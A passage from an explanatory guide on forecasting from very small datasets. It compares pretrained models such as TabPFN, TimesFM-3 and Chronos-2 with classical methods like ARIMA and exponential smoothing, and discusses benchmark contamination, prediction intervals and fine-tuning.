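The 1,200 examples carry less information than 1,200 independent ones would, because a cold spring or a recession affects all the branches together. If the branches' errors in the same month have a correlation of 0.3, 50 branches give only about as much information as three independent ones for estimating a pattern they share. The rolling-origin test also has to use the same cutoff date for all branches. If the network trains on month 30 of another branch and forecasts month 30 of this one, information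 about that month has leaked into training.

The evidence for training across series is strong when there are thousands of them. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network, trained across series, won the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series. But with 111 monthly series, the networks in Bandara and colleagues' study were less accurate than exponential smoothing and ARIMA. A shop with no sister branches would need data from unrelated sources, which in practice means using a model that somebody else has already trained.

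### How TabPFN works

TabPFN, which earlier sections compared with ridge regression, is a pretrained network for tables. Its developers trained it entirely on simulated data:

1. They draw a random rule for generating a table, which sets the number of columns, how the columns depend on one another and how noisy the outcome is.
2. They generate a table from the rule and hide the outcomes of some rows.
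3. The network reads the other rows, outcomes included, and predicts the hidden ones. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.
4. They repeat this with a new rule each time, for millions of tables.
5. They freeze the weights. The clinic feeds in its 40 patients and a new patient's predictors, and the network returns a probability.

This procedure approximates Bayesian prediction. For example, a much simpler simulator might draw a share of yes outcomes at random between 0% and 100% and then generate patients with that share. Across all the simulated tables in which the first three patients are a yes, the fourth is a yes 80% of the time. A network that minimises its prediction error therefore learns to predict 80%, the answer Bayes' rule gives. If the simulator only drew shares between 40% and 60%, the right answer would be 52%. The simulator thus determines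 the prior, and the forecast is an average over all the rules the simulator could have used, weighted by how well each explains the clinic's data.

The clinic gets something like the Bayesian neural network described earlier without any sampling, but it cannot easily change the prior, so repeating the analysis with a narrower and a wider prior, as advised earlier, is impractical. As a rough substitute, it can compare the predictions with those of another pretrained model, such as TabICLv2, whose developers used a different simulator.

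*TabPFN-3.5*, Prior Labs' September 2026 technical report on the newest version, lists the recommended limits of each release. Where there are two parameter counts, the first is for classification and the second for numeric outcomes.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (first version) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| TabPFN-2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 / 11 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 / 10 |
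| TabPFN-2.6 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 / 13 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 / 58 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

Even the first version accepted a table 25 times as long as the clinic's, so the larger limits do not matter here, but other changes could. Version 3.5 uses each value both on its own scale and as a rank within its column, so one extreme blood pressure has less effect on how the model represents the other patients. By default it also averages eight predictions, each from a rearranged copy of the table.

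### Evidence for TabPFN on small tables

On the 36 smaller datasets of the TabArena benchmark, TabPFN version 3.5 has an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 1,796. Version 3 has 1,611, and the best model trained from scratch, a tuned and averaged neural network, has 1,455. The 341-point gap between version 3.5 and the neural network corresponds to version 3.5 winning about 88% of their comparisons. The neural network took about an hour of training per 1,000 rows, and TabPFN took about two seconds. But even these smaller datasets have at least 500 training rows, more than 12 times as many as the clinic has.

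*Beyond IID* (2026), whose contributors include Prior Labs staff, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Pretrained models were clearly best on datasets with 100 to 1,000 training rows, and the study excluded smaller ones. They did worse than tuned trees and neural networks when the test rows came from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, so the clinic's cross-validated AUC may not hold at another clinic.

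Prior Labs reports that version 3.5 matches the best competitor on such grouped data, for datasets of up to 100,000 rows. After the benchmark exposed the weakness, the company adjusted its simulator to produce more grouped tables. This makes the result somewhat less independent, although no test rows leaked into training.

The evidence for datasets with fewer than 100 rows comes from the two benchmarks described earlier. Older versions of TabPFN ranked first on the soil data but had no clear lead over ridge regression in Knauer and colleagues' fairer comparison. A clinic with 40 patients could reasonably expect a small gain over ridge regression, but could not confirm it from its own data.

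With only 40 patients, it helps that TabPFN has no settings that need tuning, so ordinary five-fold cross-validation is enough and no patients have to be set aside for an inner loop. The licence is more of an obstacle. Anyone may download and evaluate version 3.5, but commercial or production use of the model or its outputs requires a paid licence, and patient care would probably count as such use.

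### Pretrained models for time series

Developers of time series models train them in much the same way, though most use real series. They hide the end of a series, have the network forecast it from the earlier part, adjust the weights, and repeat this with another series. TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters. Its training data contain more than a trillion observations, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and simulated series.

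The network cuts a series into patches of 32 observations, so the shop's 36 months take up two patches, the first mostly padding. It returns nine quantiles for each future month, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the median is the point forecast. Chronos-2, from Amazon, has 120 million parameters. TiRex has 35 million and is a recurrent network, meaning it reads the series in order and updates an internal memory as it goes.

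Such models commonly learn quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss, which weights forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for every unit by which sales exceed the forecast and 0.1 for every unit by which they fall short. If the forecast is 600 units, the loss is 45 for sales of 650 and 5 for sales of 550. The total loss is lowest when sales exceed the forecast one time in ten.

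The owner does not have to specify that the data are monthly or that December matters, but the network then has to infer both from 36 numbers, using what it learned from other series.

### Training on simulated series alone

Real training data bring problems with licences and with overlap between training and test sets. Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, avoided both by training on about a billion simulated series. Their simulator, SarSim0, works in three stages:

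1. It generates a series from a seasonal ARIMA model with random coefficients, restricted so that the series cannot explode.
2. It combines two such series with different seasonal periods, for example a daily cycle whose size varies over the week.
3. It adds noise with occasional bursts, whose size depends on the level of the series.

The researchers trained several standard network designs on these series and tested them on two collections of real data. GiftEval has 23 varied datasets, many of them noisy, and its scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1. The M-Series collection has over 100,000 mostly shorter series, largely from business and economics, and its scores are average MASE.

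| Model | GiftEval | M-Series |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST trained on SarSim0 | 0.837 | 0.877 |
| N-BEATS trained on SarSim0 | 0.849 | 0.869 |
| Chronos-Base | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| Automatic ARIMA, fitted to each series | 1.074 | 0.843 |
| PatchTST trained on an earlier simulator, ForecastPFN | 1.346 | 0.949 |

On GiftEval, the networks clearly beat ARIMA, although they had learned from series generated by ARIMA models. A likely reason is that automatic ARIMA chooses and estimates a model for each series separately, while the network has learned to average over many plausible models. On the M-Series, which look more like the shop's data, ARIMA had the lowest error.

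Results differed more between simulators than between networks. Oreshkin and colleagues used far more series and a more varied simulator than the studies of simulated series described earlier, which may be why their results were better. When they removed the second stage, PatchTST's error on GiftEval rose by about 10%.

The noise in the third stage helped on GiftEval but often hurt on the M-Series. The researchers also looked for the real monthly series that differed most from the simulated ones, and found mainly sudden shifts in level and isolated spikes. The month when a burst water main closed the shop is one such event, so a network trained on SarSim0 has had few examples like it.

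### A test on 7,200 simulated series

The most direct evidence on short histories comes from Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, who compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on series that they generated themselves. No model could have seen these series in training. They used nine processes:

- three without seasons, in which each value depends on recent values or errors, one of them with a steady drift;
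- one like these, but with noise whose size changes over time;
- two with a yearly cycle, one from a seasonal ARIMA model and one from exponential smoothing;
- one with a sudden jump in level;
- one with growth that levels off;
- one with intermittent demand, where about 70% of the values are zero.

For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in all, and forecast the next 12 values. They fixed the methods and hypotheses before making any forecasts, but added many of the later analyses afterwards. They gave the classical methods the correct seasonal period and TimesFM-3 only the observations. The table shows the average MASE on the two seasonal processes.

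| Process and length | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA, 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Exponential smoothing, 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Exponential smoothing, 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
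| Exponential smoothing, 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Exponential smoothing, 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

With 24 months, automatic exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive, even on data that an exponential smoothing process had generated. TimesFM-3 matched seasonal naive on that data and was clearly worse on the seasonal ARIMA data. With four or more yearly cycles, ARIMA's error was lower than TimesFM-3's by 21% to 24% on the seasonal ARIMA data and by 4% to 12% on the exponential smoothing data. The table's error of 2.41 for exponential smoothing at 96 months is due to a software fault, and another program gives 1.04.

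The failure at 24 months came from leaving out the season rather than overfitting it. Automatic exponential smoothing chose a seasonal model for 8.5% of the seasonal ARIMA series and none of the other series, and automatic ARIMA never chose one. The AICc penalty explains this for exponential smoothing. Counting the noise variance, a seasonal model without a trend has 15 parameters and the simplest non-seasonal model has three. The seasonal model gets the lower AICc only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by 97% with 24 months of data, 73% with 36 and 55% with 48.

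The study did not test the shop's 36 months, but these thresholds suggest that the software would pick up a strong Christmas peak and might miss a moderate seasonal pattern. The owner should check which model the software chose. If the model is not seasonal but the shop's sales are, the owner can force a seasonal model or use seasonal naive.

### Robustness and its limits

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, ARIMA in 10 and seasonal naive in 4. More strikingly, TimesFM-3 rarely did badly. The table gives each method's largest error relative to the best method for the same process and length.

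| Method | Worst ratio to the best method |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.18 |
| ARIMA | 2.22 |
| TiRex | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.75 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.65 to 5.70 |

Seasonal naive did so badly because it cannot follow growth. Among the pretrained models, only TimesFM-3 had a much better worst case than ARIMA. When Ebrahim and colleagues drew the parameters of each process at random, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to 1.56, still below the 2.12 of the best classical method.

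Part of this advantage depends on the comparison with seasonal naive. In another version of the test, the classical methods had to detect the seasonal period themselves. ARIMA's worst ratio was then 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. This was because seasonal naive, without the correct period, was a weaker baseline at 24 months, not because ARIMA had improved.

Much of ARIMA's weakness on short series comes from having to choose the model's form. On the three non-seasonal processes without changing noise, choosing the form from 24 observations raised ARIMA's error by 10% to 14%. When ARIMA was given the correct form and had to estimate only its coefficients, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 comparisons. A forecaster who knows the right form from experience therefore has an advantage over the pretrained network.

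The owner cannot simply give TimesFM-3 this knowledge, because supplying the time of year as an extra input raised its error in seven of the eight seasonal cases.

TimesFM-3's advantage also fades at long horizons. Between 25 and 48 steps ahead, ARIMA's worst ratio was smaller than TimesFM-3's (1.41 against 1.80, excluding the growth process). On growth series that had levelled off near 200, all three pretrained models tested at that horizon forecast a decline, and TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128. The owner should compare any forecast more than two years ahead with recent sales.

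On intermittent demand, such as sales of a product that sells in one month out of three, TimesFM-3 beat every general-purpose classical method on MASE, but a forecast of zero for every month did even better. MASE is lower for forecasts close to the median, and the median month has no sales. An owner who used either forecast to order stock would run out.

### Real series cut to 24 months

Ebrahim and colleagues then tested each method on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. Each method forecast the next 18 months from the last 24 months, the last 48 months, or the full history (median 281 months). The table shows average MASE.

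| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.050 | 0.972 | 0.922 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

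With 24 months of data, TiRex's error was 6% lower and TimesFM-3's 5% lower than that of the best classical method, an average of three models. The study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. With 48 months, the two models no longer had an advantage, so with 36 the owner might expect a gain of a few percent at most, too small to detect with the shop's 12 test forecasts.

Seasonal naive was the worst method here but one of the best on the simulated seasonal series. The M4 series have stronger trends than the simulated ones, and seasonal naive ignores trends. A shop with steady sales and a sharp December peak is closer to the simulated series, while a fast-growing shop is closer to M4.

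The researchers tried to predict TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA on each M4 series from the most similar simulated series. The correlation between predicted and actual advantage was only 0.06, so the owner cannot reliably choose between the two methods by looking at the trend and seasonality of the shop's sales.

On the full histories, four of the competition's original 2018 entries were more accurate than every pretrained model. The developers of those entries had been able to learn from the other series in the competition. The best entry, which learned how to weight several statistical models, had an error 17% below that of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, compared with 14% for TimesFM-3 and 11% for ARIMA.

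A shop cannot use the released TimesFM-3 model to plan its stock, because the weights are licensed for non-commercial use only. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 have permissive licences. TimesFM-2.5 was almost as good as TimesFM-3 with 24 months of data, but slightly worse than the classical average with 48. Computing time is not an obstacle, since TimesFM-3 took about 0.05 seconds per series on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.4 seconds for automatic ARIMA.

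### Test data seen in training

A pretrained model can score well on a public dataset because its training data included the test values. The forecaster cannot fix this form of leakage, called contamination, because it happened before the model's release. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to test 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could change the percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

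This problem could affect the M4 results. TimesFM-3's documentation lists training data with the M4 monthly series removed, but it doesn't fully describe the simulated data. The original Chronos was trained on M4 monthly data, excluding only the final 18 months of each series. Cutting the input history to 24 months cannot remove anything a model has memorised.

To get data that the models could not have memorised, the researchers forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented training data end in 2023. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average, both at 0.556, Chronos-2 at 0.593 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. TimesFM-3 was significantly better only than seasonal naive, which scored 0.896. On a few series, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement too far, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024, and this raised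 its average.

These results are less favourable to pretrained models than those on M4. Possible reasons include contamination and differences in how the economic series behave. Each model had 240 months of history, so the test does not show how the models compare when the classical methods have little data to fit.

Contamination makes published scores less reliable. The owner's rolling-origin test on the shop's private sales is small, but it isn't contaminated, because nobody has trained a model on those sales.

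### Prediction intervals

Even an accurate model can give misleading intervals. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six pretrained models on road traffic, electricity use in Poland and US share prices. For traffic counts, the 80% intervals from an earlier version of TimesFM contained close to 80% of outcomes ten seconds ahead, but only about 7% at 1,800 seconds. Coverage for TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed within six percentage points of 80% at every traffic horizon.

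The traffic forecasts used far more data than the shop has and looked much further ahead. At a horizon of 12 steps on the simulated series, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes on average at every series length from 24 to 200, but coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across processes and lengths. On the M4 series, average coverage was about 76%.

TimesFM-3 gives no quantiles beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it cannot supply a 95% interval, but the owner can build one with conformal prediction. A pretrained model estimates no parameters from the shop's sales, so the rolling-origin test can start at 12 months and yield enough errors for a 95% interval. If the shop's market does not change, this interval would probably be too wide, because the early errors would come from forecasts based on a single year of sales.

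### Macroeconomic forecasts and fine-tuning

Economic statistics are a hard test for pretrained models because the series are short and noisy and make up little of the usual training data. Statistical offices also revise their figures after publication, so a model trained on the revised figures has information that no forecaster had at the time.

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a model that avoids both contamination and revised data. They trained a network of only one million parameters on about ten million simulated series, which took roughly a day on one graphics processor. Then, for each month in which they made a forecast, they

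1. took the economic data exactly as published at that date;
2. fitted several standard econometric models to them, and also resampled them in blocks;
3. generated 2,100 artificial datasets from these models and resamples;
4. trained the network further on these datasets for about nine minutes.

The model was tested on 123 US monthly series from 1999 to 2024, leaving out the first half of 2020. The table gives the median, over all series, of the model's root mean square error divided by that of a simple model that predicts each value from the one before. A value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the simple one.

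| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST's typical gain over the simple model was 3% one month ahead and 0.5% a year ahead, which is small for such a complex method. It did better on 86% of the series one month ahead and about 75% a year ahead. Some gains were large, such as for payroll employment, where the error was 25% lower one month ahead and 10% lower a year ahead.

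MACROCAST and Chronos-2 had nearly the same accuracy, which is useful evidence on contamination because Chronos-2's training data may have included some of the test figures and MACROCAST's could not have. A million parameters and well-chosen simulated data were enough to nearly match a model more than 100 times larger.

The shop's owner cannot easily copy the second stage, because most of the information in the artificial datasets came from hundreds of months of data on over 100 related series. With only 36 months of one series, the fitted models would be so uncertain that the simulations would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions.

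Fine-tuning a large pretrained model directly on the shop's sales is also unwise. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample made most of its forecasts worse, probably because the model overfitted. Sprangers and colleagues saw the same effect in much smaller networks.

A safer way to use the shop's own data is to leave the pretrained model's weights unchanged and average its forecast with that of a simple seasonal model. In an earlier comparison that Carriero and colleagues cite, a hybrid of econometric and pretrained models was consistently more accurate than either kind alone. That comparison used economic statistics, so averaging is a reasonable default for a shop, but the comparison didn't test it on shop data.
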